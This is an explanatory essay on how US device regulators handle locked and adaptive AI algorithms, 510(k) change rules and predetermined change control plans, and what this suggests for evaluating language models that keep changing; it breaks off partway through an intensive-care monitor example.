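# Locked and adaptive algorithms in medical device regulation, and what they offer for evaluating AI models that keep changing

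## How medical devices are approved and when a change needs new approval

In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a medical device of moderate or high risk. The FDA grants permission for a particular product, based on evidence about that product. Manufacturers keep changing their products, so the law needs a rule for which changes require them to return to the regulator. Software that learns from data strains this rule because its makers can produce a new version whenever new data arrive. Developers of large language models and other general AI systems face a looser form of the same problem, because when they update a model that has already been tested, nobody is sure whether the test result still holds. Device regulators have worked on this question for longer, and now approve some changes before manufacturers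 make them.

### When software is a medical device

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose. The definition, quoted in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers any instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It excludes articles that work chiefly through chemical action or metabolism, as drugs do. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray can therefore itself be a device, even if it runs on an ordinary hospital computer. Regulators call this "software as a medical device". Congress has excluded some software from the definition. The FDA discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) lists the exclusions: software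 for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, storing or displaying data, and some limited kinds of clinical decision support.

Much therefore depends on a device's *intended use*, meaning the medical purpose, users and patients for which the FDA has authorised it. The manufacturer must state this in writing. Under the regulation reprinted in MedDeviceGuide's *21 CFR 807 Subpart E* (2026), the summary of an application must describe the diseases or conditions that the device will diagnose or treat and, where appropriate, the patients it is for. Two products with identical code can have different intended uses. In one of the FDA's examples, a program produces a confidence score that doctors use as an aid, and the intended use changes when the manufacturer starts selling the same score as a definitive diagnosis. In another, the manufacturer extends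 a product from adults to children.

### Three routes to market

Most devices that need review take the route known as *510(k)*, after a section of the governing statute. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* defines this as being as safe and effective as the predicate. If a device carries low to moderate risk but has no predicate, the manufacturer can file a *De Novo* request. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a device that is granted this request may then serve as a predicate for later ones. High-risk devices need *premarket approval* (PMA), for which the manufacturer must use evidence about the device itself to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

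Nearly all medical AI devices have taken the first route. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a count of the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025, in which 1,376 of 1,430 devices (96%) came through 510(k). So the 510(k) rule on changes matters most here.

### The default rule on changes

Under title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) if it plans to change a device in a way that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or to make a major change to the intended use. It must file at least 90 days before it plans to put the changed device on the market, and it may not sell that device until the FDA has cleared it. The manufacturer cannot amend the old clearance. FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*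 states that the company must submit a new 510(k), although a shorter version, the Special 510(k), may be enough if the intended use and the fundamental technology stay the same.

Much depends on what "could significantly affect" means, and the FDA has acknowledged that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret the phrase differently. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is the agency's fullest explanation for software. It treats improvements the same way as harms, so a company that modifies its device to improve clinical outcomes significantly will probably have to file. A company must also file if its risk assessment concludes that a change could have a significant effect, even if routine testing finds no problems. Each new version has to be compared with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the company's previous release, so several small changes can together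 require a filing even if none of them would alone.

Many changes don't need a new 510(k). These usually include patches that only strengthen cybersecurity and fixes that only bring the device back to its cleared specification. The manufacturer decides whether to file. If it decides not to, it must record its reasons, and an FDA investigator may later ask to see them. So even the ordinary system relies a good deal on companies' assessments of their own changes.

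Section 814.39(a), the corresponding rule for devices with premarket approval, is broader. The company must file a *supplement* before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, whether or not the effect is significant. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* sorts these filings by how much new evidence they need. A significant software change normally goes into a 180-day supplement, which the FDA must approve before the company makes the change. A minor software change may qualify for a quicker joint review. A significant change in design or performance that needs substantial clinical data gets a full review, possibly with an outside panel, and a new generation of the device may need a whole new application. The company records changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness in a periodic report or its own files.

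A law passed in December 2022 created one large exception to both rules. A company need not file for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan, a document that the FDA has authorised along with the device. FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added the exception to both sections.

### A mammography program that its maker retrains

Suppose a company sells a program that sorts screening mammograms by whether they show a suspicious lesion. The program is a classifier trained on many images that radiologists had labelled. Hospitals keep sending new labelled images, so the company retrains the classifier every three months. In testing, the cleared version caught 85 of every 100 cancers and raised a false alarm for 10 of every 100 healthy women. The retrained version has the same intended use, but it catches 88 cancers and raises 11 false alarms.

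Under the FDA's 2017 flowchart, the company first has to ask whether it made the change only for cybersecurity, and then whether the change only returns the device to its cleared specification. Neither is true here. The company then has to assess risk. A missed cancer is a serious harm, and the new version will miss some cancers that the old one caught, even if it misses fewer in total, so the company would at least have to show that safeguards in the cleared device already cover those cases. Even if it can, the last question is whether the change could significantly affect performance that bears directly on the intended use. A cancer detector's detection rate plainly bears on its intended use, and the company retrained the program to raise that rate, so it likely needs a new 510(k).

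Three months later the company has a third version. Because it had to give at least 90 days' notice before releasing the second, it may get permission to release that one about when the third is ready. It can file four times a year and always sell software that is one version behind, or it can combine its improvements and file once a year, which leaves patients with the older program for longer. Neither option seems good if the new versions are better.

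Another problem, besides the delay, is that the 2017 guidance suits software that people write line by line. It advises that changing one part of a program is less likely to have unintended effects if the program has a planned, modular structure, but retraining a classifier typically adjusts numbers throughout it at once, leaving no module unchanged. The guidance also assumes that software failures are systematic, so traditional statistics cannot give their probability. It says a company that cannot estimate the overall probability of harm should judge the risk by severity alone. That is reasonable for a bug in an infusion pump, but anyone with enough labelled images can measure a classifier's error rate. The default rule makes little use of such measurements because it depends on what a change *could* do. Measuring what the change did cannot by itself excuse the company from filing.

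There is a decent argument for continuing to require a new application for each retraining. The company chooses the test images, runs the test and profits from the result, so someone outside the company should review the test. But outside review doesn't obviously require a new application every time.

By 2019, the FDA expected many changes to AI devices to involve retraining on new data or altering the algorithm's architecture, and it wrote that under the 2017 guidance these changes would be subject to review before release. One of its examples was software that becomes more sensitive to suspicious breast lesions in digital mammograms. The AI devices it had authorised until then were typically "locked", meaning that they gave the same result for the same input and did not change with use. The FDA acknowledged that the traditional system was not designed for algorithms that do change.

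### Training, tuning and test data

Whether a company files once or four times a year, the core of what it can show about a retrained classifier is a test result, and that result is only as good as the data behind it. The FDA distinguishes three sets of data. (The definitions here are from the December 2024 text of its guidance on change control plans; the current version dates from August 2025.)

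The manufacturer uses *training data* to build the model, including its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. It uses *tuning data* to compare trained models, typically a handful that differ in architecture or in settings such as how fast they learn. Engineers often call this step "validation", but the FDA avoids that word here because in device regulation validation means showing that a finished product does what it should. The manufacturer uses *test data*, which must never have been used in training, to estimate how well the trained model performs. Test data should be independent of the other two sets and should generally come from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data.

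Test data should also typically represent the patients and settings for which the manufacturer intends the device, for instance in age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. This requirement is demanding but clear for the mammography program, because women who attend screening are a definable population and a company can collect images from a fair sample of them. If it does, "88 of every 100 cancers" estimates the share of cancers this version would catch among the women it is meant for.

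A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so after retraining, the company had to run the test again to learn that the figure had changed from 85 to 88. Repeating the test takes little effort if the test images are still reliable. They become less reliable with use, because a company that tries many versions on the same images and keeps the best scorer has in effect started tuning on its test data.

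### What an evaluation of a general-purpose model measures

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many tasks and has no single intended use. A familiar example is the large language model, which learns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, write programs, translate or summarise. The trade publication MedTech Dive, reporting on the FDA's list of AI devices, uses the related term "foundation models" for large models with many possible purposes, and describes them as one of the challenges regulators face.

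To evaluate such a model, a tester gives it a set of tasks, grades its answers against a key or marking scheme, and reports a score. The tester also has to settle many details that the model's name doesn't specify. Most deployed models receive a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before anything the user types. Other settings control how much randomness goes into each answer and how long the model may reason before giving it. The model may have tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, and the developer may have added filters that block some requests. Any of these can change the score, so an evaluation measures one version of the model in one configuration. For example, a model that gets a question about drug interactions wrong from memory may get it right with a search engine, even though its weights are the same.

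An evaluation of a language model is also a weaker measurement than the mammography test, even before the model changes. A company can sample women who attend screening, but nobody can draw a representative sample of a language model's uses, so testers choose tasks to represent the uses they care about or can easily grade. It is also harder to keep the test questions independent of the training data, because a model trained on much of the public internet may already have been trained on them.

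When a developer changes an AI system, for example by retraining the model, rewriting the system prompt or loosening a filter, the old score strictly describes a system that people no longer use. Repeating every evaluation after every change would be slow and expensive, but trusting old scores until somebody complains would make them worth very little. Device law handles the same problem by having the manufacturer judge whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can judge this against the device's intended use, because an authorised device is safe and effective *for* that use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a change that makes no difference to someone translating letters may matter a good deal to someone asking about a medicine. What must evaluators know about a change to decide that an earlier test result still applies?

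## What locked and continuously learning mean

Evaluators first need to know whether the system has changed since the test, and it isn't always clear what should count as a change. A common starting point is the FDA's 2019 definition, under which an algorithm is "locked" if it both gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use.

### Two conditions that can come apart

The FDA's examples of locked algorithms were look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. These are all normally *repeatable*, so a classifier given the same mammogram twice returns the same score both times. They are also *unchanged by use*, because scoring a mammogram doesn't alter the program. It hardly matters which condition one checks for such algorithms. The FDA mentioned only repeatability in the main text of its paper and gave the full definition in a footnote.

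A program can fail the FDA's definition of locked without being adaptive. Let $f$ be the program, $\theta$ its weights and $x$ the input. A locked classifier computes $f_\theta(x)$ with $\theta$ fixed. An *adaptive* algorithm replaces $\theta$ as it learns, so the same $x$ may give a different result next month. But a program can also keep $\theta$ fixed and use a random number $r$ in its calculation, which gives $f_\theta(x, r)$. This program is neither locked nor adaptive, because it can give different answers to the same question even though it never learns. This gap mattered little for the classifiers the FDA had in mind, since a trained classifier normally makes no random draws, but it matters a lot for language models, which often do.

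The FDA also allowed for people to update locked algorithms by hand, so "locked" doesn't mean permanent. The mammography classifier that its maker retrains every three months is locked between releases. Someone who knows only that a hospital's software is locked can't tell whether it is the version the FDA reviewed.

### Learning and updating

The FDA described a spectrum from locked to continuously learning algorithms. At the continuously learning end, an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, and software may run that whole process, including the checks on each new version. The algorithm might adapt to suit one hospital's patients or one doctor's preferences, to improve as data accumulate, or to change the device's intended use.

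Adaptation has two stages. *Learning* produces a new version of the algorithm that behaves differently, for instance by training on additional cases. The *update* puts that version into use. Only the update affects patients, so a company could retrain its mammography classifier every night without changing anyone's diagnosis, as long as it didn't release the new versions.

Somebody can therefore test the new version between learning and updating, but continuous learning leaves very little time to do so. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* separates systems that adjust their parameters almost in real time from those that a company retrains in batches and releases periodically, and argues that the frequency and scope of change affect how feasible oversight is. This seems right because a company that releases four versions a year can test each on a few thousand new images, while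 a program that updated itself after every patient would produce new versions much faster than anyone could collect images to test them.

In 2019 the FDA distinguished algorithms by how they respond to a repeated input. Its December 2024 guidance instead distinguishes changes by whether a person takes part between learning and updating. It equates *automatic* changes, which the software implements itself, with continuous learning. *Manual* changes require human input, action, review or a decision at some step. A manufacturer can seek advance approval for either kind or for a mixture.

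The newer distinction is easier to apply to the mammography company, whose engineers retrain, test and release each version themselves. But it doesn't depend on how carefully they check each version. Under its wording, an engineer who studies every missed cancer before a release and one who only presses a button are both taking a manual step. Software that automatically rejects any version with a lower detection rate might protect patients better than the engineer who only presses a button.

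### The case for locking

The best argument for locking an algorithm is that the hospital then uses the same algorithm the company tested. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes US device regulation as built on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged, an expectation that locked algorithms roughly meet.

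Some regulators require locked algorithms. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use, and requires a locked algorithm that returns identical results for identical inputs. If a manufacturer retrains the algorithm on new data and its performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount, the regulator treats this as a major change, which needs a new review. Statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the change, so a company with few test images could miss a real decline, while one with a huge test set might need a new review for a trivial difference.

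*A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms in European law, and suggests that manufacturers may freeze their models as a result.

Besides the loss of a valid test, an algorithm that learns in use brings new ways to fail. The philosophers Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe several:

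- It may pick up a dangerous association. One system for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned to rate patients with asthma as low risk, because of a correlation that was true of its training data but misleading. That system learned this before anyone relied on it. An adaptive one could learn the same thing after approval.
- It may overwrite what it learned earlier while absorbing new data, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*, and suddenly perform badly.
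- An attacker may feed it false data. An attack on a locked system can only corrupt individual outputs, but an adaptive system may carry the damage into every later use.

Doctors also have to judge how much to trust a program, and an adaptive one might change faster than they can relearn its strengths and weaknesses. Hatherley and Sparrow concede that doctors already cope with tools that improve over the years and differ between hospitals.

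### How a fixed model gets worse

The case against locking starts from the fact that patients and medical practice change even if the software doesn't. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) used the term "update problem" for the regulator's choice between authorising only the version that the company submitted and authorising an algorithm that can go on learning. They argued that this choice gets too much attention. In the manuscript version, they wrote that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks of medical AI, and they listed three. *Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and what the model predicts. *Instability* means, roughly, that a model may treat similar patients differently.

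All of these can affect a locked model. Suppose the mammography program catches 92 of every 100 cancers in women whose breast tissue is mostly fatty, and 80 of every 100 in women with dense tissue, where tumours are harder to see. If two thirds of the cancers occur in the first group, the program catches 88 of every 100 overall. If the clinic's patients change so that each group accounts for half of the cancers, it catches 86. The software hasn't changed and reads any given mammogram as well as before, but the figure from the original test is now wrong for this clinic. Concept drift would be worse. If pathologists began to classify as cancer a kind of lesion they had previously considered harmless, the program would keep giving the old answer.

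In response to the FDA's 2019 proposal for plans that describe future changes to an algorithm, Babic and colleagues argued for less effort on such plans and more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment. In a passage quoted in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warned that "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates" or new types of data can cause costly mistakes. New types of data can cause such mistakes in locked algorithms as well as adaptive ones.

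They are right that locking guarantees much less than it appears to, but monitoring isn't a full substitute for it. A clinic may not learn that the program missed a cancer until months or years later, when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. An algorithm that updates every day will have changed many times by then. Locking also makes monitoring more informative. If a fixed program starts to miss more cancers, its maker can rule out a change in the weights and look for changes in the patients, the scanners or how doctors use it. With an adaptive program, the learning itself could also be the cause.

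The performance of fixed models declines over time, so they should be replaced periodically, but a company can do this with new locked versions. The decline therefore doesn't show that devices should learn continuously. How often a model should be replaced depends on how quickly its performance declines, which must be measured for each device.

### Variation over time and between hospitals

Most of this debate concerns change over time, which Hatherley and Sparrow call *diachronic evolution*. They argue that people have neglected *synchronic variation*, the differences between copies of the same system at the same time. If each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's own patients, the copies will become different, and the same scan may eventually get different results at two hospitals. One test result then can't describe every copy. Regulators would have to monitor each one, and the more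 copies there are, the more likely it is that one of them goes badly wrong.

Manufacturers can sometimes prevent this through *federated learning*, in which many hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own data. All of them use the same version. But hospitals need suitable computers and data in a common format, which some can't afford. An implanted device would have to send out what it had learned and accept updates, which adds privacy risks and gives hackers a way in.

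Using the same model everywhere can also harm patients. It may do worse at a particular hospital than a model tuned to that hospital's patients, and those who get worse results may belong to groups that are a minority in the pooled data. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore think that forbidding local variation creates a conflict of values. But local learning can also be unfair, since one hospital's copy may stop improving while the others get better.

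I find it hard to see how a regulator could settle this in general. But the fixed mammography program performs differently wherever the patients differ, so requiring all hospitals to run identical software doesn't give their patients equal care. It only lets one set of tests, with results broken down by type of patient, describe the software they all use.

### Has any self-updating device reached the market?

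As of late 2026, regulators have probably not approved any device whose AI model retrains itself in use without a person releasing each version. The evidence is indirect. Hatherley and Sparrow wrote in 2022 that regulators had approved only locked systems. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, from October 2026, still describes most medical AI in use as effectively locked and names no exceptions. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, the law firm Katten's summary of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, lists continuous learning in deployed devices among the complexities that the agency has yet to address.

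Some insulin pumps are borderline cases because they adjust their dosing to the wearer's past glucose readings. This might count as adaptive under the broad 2019 wording, but it is very different from a diagnostic model that changes its own weights. Europe doesn't seem about to be the first to allow such models, either. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticises the planned changes to EU law for not changing how the law treats continuously learning algorithms.

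### A language model with frozen weights

Most of the debate about adaptive devices has therefore been about products that hardly exist. Language models raise a different problem, because a model whose weights never change can still give different answers to the same question.

When a language model gives different outputs for the same input, the variation is usually deliberate. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisers, notes that manufacturers may intend generative products to vary their outputs for the same input, whereas people generally consider other AI models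 reproducible.

A model's answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

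The variation arises because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The researchers traced the variation to *batching*. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order in which the graphics chip adds. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics chip 1,000 times, the results matched exactly. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model selects, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

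When the researchers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of their method took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the standard software took 26.

The experiment used one prompt on one model, and both birthplaces are correct, so it doesn't measure how much a test score would change. It does show that "the same input" is ambiguous. The server is repeatable if "input" means the whole batch of requests, but a user sees only one of those requests and can't control the others.

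Retrieved documents and tools add to the ambiguity. Suppose a hospital's assistant looks up a dosing guideline before it answers. If the publisher revises the guideline, the assistant may answer the same question differently with the same weights. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* argues that the locked/adaptive distinction fits such systems poorly, because they adapt when the outside source changes. If the assistant also saves notes from its conversations and consults them later, it changes with use, even though nobody has retrained it.

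The model's output is $f_\theta(x, r, b, d)$, where $r$ stands for the random draws, $b$ for the batch and $d$ for the documents and tool results. A frozen model gives the same output when everything inside the brackets is held fixed, but a user normally controls only the input $x$.

### Which condition matters for evaluation

Evaluators don't need a model to give the same answer every time. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a tester who asks once learns little, but one who asks 100 times will usually get within about six percentage points of the true rate. Testers can measure variation from random draws and server load this way, provided that the system and its settings stay the same. Rare failures are harder to detect. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has only a 63% chance of seeing it.

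It matters much more that the system hasn't changed since somebody tested it. Repeating a test in March, however many times, can't show how a system will behave after its weights change in April. The FDA's phrase "does not change *with use*" is too narrow for language models, which can also change in other ways. The developer may replace the weights without notice, or someone may edit the documents that the model consults. An old score still describes the system fairly only if each input leads to the same *distribution* of outputs as before, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. Even then, as with the mammography program, the overall score can shift if people start to ask different questions.

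The FDA's August 2026 paper separates these issues better than its 2019 definition did. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper lists different outputs for similar prompts and changes through updates to the underlying model as separate characteristics of generative devices.

Repeatability makes changes easy for evaluators to spot. If a system always gives the same answer to the same complete input, a single different answer proves that something has changed. A different answer from an ordinary language model service proves almost nothing, because Thinking Machines got 80 different answers to the same prompt from a model that hadn't changed. To detect a change in such a service, a tester has to collect many answers before and after the suspected change and compare the two sets statistically.

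## How a predetermined change control plan works

In a *predetermined change control plan*, or PCCP, a company tells the regulator in advance how it will change a device and how it will test each change, so nobody has to infer the changes later from the device's answers. The mammography company could use such a plan to ask once for permission to retrain its classifier, instead of asking every three months.

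The FDA has to decide on the plan before any retrained version exists, so it reviews the company's method for making and testing new versions instead of their test results.

### From a discussion paper to a law

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that companies write two documents. The *pre-specifications* would describe what the company expected to change, drawing a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The *algorithm change protocol* would describe how the company would make those changes and control their risks. The present system keeps this split between "what" and "how".

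The FDA wrote in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to carry out the idea fully. It accepted some plans before it had those powers, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, a news report on an international forum of device regulators. On 29 December 2022, Congress created the exception for authorised plans by adding section 515C to the main US statute on medical devices. The section lets the FDA require a plan to include performance requirements, labelling that keeps users safe as the device changes, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. The section applies to every type of device, as officials pointed out in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

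The law is narrower than the 2019 proposal on changes related to intended use. The discussion paper included some of these, such as extending a program from adults to children, as changes the two documents might cover. Section 515C requires a changed device to stay within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023, a final text in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, a newsletter from a private firm with no connection to the agency, reports that the new version removed references to Biden-era AI policy, which seems to be the main change. The December 2024 text cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and took its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order. The procedure appears to be the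 same. The FDA describes the same three parts in its summary of the 2025 version, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, mention a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which the 2024 text also had.

The FDA recommends the three-part structure in its guidance but does not require it, so a company may organise its plan differently if it still meets the law. The law limits changes under the plan to the device's intended use.

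### What the company may change

A plan begins with the *description of modifications*, which lists the changes the company intends to make and its reason for each. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each of which the company can test. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague. "Retrain the classifier on new mammograms from the same screening population, to detect more cancers without raising more false alarms" is closer to what the agency wants, although a real plan would need far more detail.

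The company should also state how often it expects to update the device and whether a person or the software itself will put each update into use. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that companies limit how much these can change the device. If copies of the device will differ between hospitals or patients, the company should explain which local conditions justify this.

The list defines a *modification envelope*, the declared range of changes within which the earlier approval still applies. The standard case is retraining on new data of the same kind from the same population. A company may also plan to accept the same type of input from new sources, such as another manufacturer's scanners, or to add a few new inputs, such as the patient's age. It may plan to adapt the device for a particular group within the patient population the device already covers, once the company has enough data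 on that group.

The FDA requires a device to stay within its intended use and generally wants it to stay within its *indications for use*, which state the conditions and patients the device is for. The agency believes it would struggle to judge most changes to the intended use or indications in advance. Very small changes don't belong in a plan because a company can already make them without a submission.

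In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company sells software that analyses photographs of skin lesions from a specific camera. Its plan lets it add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It tests two eligible phones and finds that the software performs as well on them, so it can add them. It can't use the plan to add a thermographic camera, which the plan doesn't mention, or to release a version for patients instead of doctors.

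In another example, a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It retrains the model on the same images to recognise a collapsed lung, and the model does this as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes. Despite this accuracy, the company needs a new submission because its plan didn't list the change.

Companies therefore have to know in advance what they will want to change, which is hard for some products. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on mental health devices that use generative AI, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific the planned changes can be "given the nature of the technology". The mammography company knows which two error rates it hopes to improve, but a company that retrains a therapy chatbot may alter its replies in thousands of kinds of conversation at once, and could hardly list them all.

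### How the company makes and tests a change

The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Under data management, the company explains how it will collect new data, from which patients and at how many sites. It also explains how it will replace old data as patients and medical practice change, and how it will keep the test data away from the engineers who train the model. If it plans to reuse the test data, it should say how it will stop those engineers from learning too much about the data from repeated results.

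The company must also choose a *reference standard*, its best available way of determining the right answer for each case. For mammograms, this might be a biopsy or the judgement of several radiologists. The FDA asks whether errors in an imperfect standard are independent of the device's errors. Shared errors can make the device look more accurate than it is. Suppose a test set contains 100 cancers, and the radiologists who label the images miss 10 of them. The program finds 85 and misses 15, including the same 10. Measured against the radiologists' labels, it finds 85 of 90 cancers, or 94%, but its true detection rate is 85%.

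The retraining part identifies which components of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, which might be a scheduled date, a certain amount of new data, or evidence that the incoming data have drifted. The company should separately justify any change to the model's architecture, such as adding layers to a neural network.

Performance evaluation is the core of the protocol. The company commits to specific measurements, statistical tests and pass marks before it has any results, so it can't choose a flattering measure later. It should check results for high-risk groups of patients, and check that a gain in one respect, such as finding more cancers, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as raising more false alarms. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, since small losses could otherwise add up over several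 updates. The FDA notes that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes.

The update procedures cover what happens after a version passes. The company says who will receive the version and when, whether users can decline it, and how the company will watch for harm afterwards. For equipment with alarms, the company should explain how it will check that the alarms still work after an update. The FDA also asks whether the company has criteria for going back to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

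The FDA asks companies to consider whether they will run any data they still have from earlier patients through the new version, and whether they will tell patients whose results would differ in a way that matters. These questions are awkward for any company whose product improves. For example, some women whose mammograms the old program passed as clear would get a different result from the new one. The FDA doesn't require companies to re-examine old cases.

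The company should connect every change in its list to the methods that apply to it. The FDA suggests doing this in a table. A simplified version for the mammography program, with two planned changes, might look like this:

| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new images | New cases from screening clinics, with biopsy results; test cases stored separately | All weights, every three months | Detection rate and false alarms, compared with the original and latest versions | Same version for all hospitals; new performance figures in the instructions |
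| Accept images from a second make of scanner | Images from clinics that use the new scanner | Image preparation only; weights stay fixed | Same measures, reported separately for each scanner | Hospitals with the new scanner; revised list of compatible machines |

A reviewer can use such a table to spot changes that have no test and to see where the company plans to use one method for several changes, which may or may not be adequate.

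### Several changes at once

The last part of a plan, the *impact assessment*, covers the benefits and risks of the changes. The company assesses each change alone against the unmodified device, then all the changes together, and considers how one change affects another. It also explains how the tests in the protocol deal with the risks it found.

Changes that are harmless separately may cause problems together. Suppose the second make of scanner produces grainier images. The original classifier might read them well, but if the company later includes many of them in its training data, the classifier might get worse at reading images from the first scanner. Its average performance across both scanners might not reveal the decline.

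A plan with two optional changes allows four combinations, counting the device with neither. A plan with ten allows 1,024, and more if the company retrains the model repeatedly. Nobody will test them all in advance, which is a good reason to keep the list of changes short.

### Using the plan

A plan is optional. If a company includes one, the FDA reviews it with the device and has to be satisfied with both the device and every change the plan proposes. If the agency and the company can't resolve a problem with the plan, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. The FDA's letter of authorisation identifies the plan by title and version number, so both sides know which text applies.

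When the company later wants to make a change, it checks that the description of modifications includes the change and that it has followed the protocol and met its pass marks. If both are true, the company documents the change and releases it. If not, it uses the default rule to decide whether it needs a new submission. It probably does, because plans only cover changes that would generally have needed one without the plan.

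The company still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but it keeps that evidence in its own files. It doesn't have to wait for the regulator, but each result also goes without an outside check. The FDA has reviewed the pass mark and the method, but the company runs the test and decides whether the new version passed. Even if the company later files a submission for something else, the agency doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. It only wants a summary so that it understands the current device.

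This arrangement relies heavily on the company's *quality system*, its documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. For a high-risk device with premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a plan if it finds that the company's manufacturing methods or controls don't meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may refuse on those grounds only if the failure could present a serious risk to health. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so the stricter rule applies to few of them.

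### Failed tests and broken plans

The FDA wants companies to promise in the protocol that if a new version misses a pass mark and they can't resolve the problem, they will record the failure and leave the change out. A company may repeat a test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Corrupted image files would presumably qualify. This exception is reasonable but needs watching, because a company that kept finding excuses to repeat its tests would eventually pass one by luck.

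The FDA calls it a *deviation* whenever a company doesn't or can't follow its plan. Its examples include problems with data or retraining and failure to meet the performance criteria. The last example is a little confusing, since the plan itself says what to do after a failed test. A failed test probably counts as a deviation only if the company releases the change anyway rather than dropping it.

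A company acting in good faith can also end up outside its plan. In one of the FDA's examples, a company's plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings so that it works better for patients with a particular condition. But when the company validates the new model, it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. The FDA approved the change on the understanding that the company would test it as the protocol described, and a different reference standard could give a different result.

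Deviating from the plan generally makes a device "adulterated" and "misbranded", terms that cover devices made or labelled in breach of the law, and the FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction. A company can decide not to make a planned change, or file an ordinary submission for it instead, without deviating from the plan.

### A patient monitor in intensive care

The first example in Appendix B of the FDA's guidance shows how the parts work together. In it, a company sells software for intensive care units. The software receives signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and an AI model checks them for patterns that occur as a patient becomes unstable. If the model detects one, the software sounds an alarm so staff can act quickly.

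False alarms are a nuisance and may lead staff to ignore real ones, so the company's plan lets it retrain the model on more data to reduce them. A new version passes if it produces significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, stays within a *non-inferiority margin* of the original device's. This margin is the largest acceptable loss of performance.

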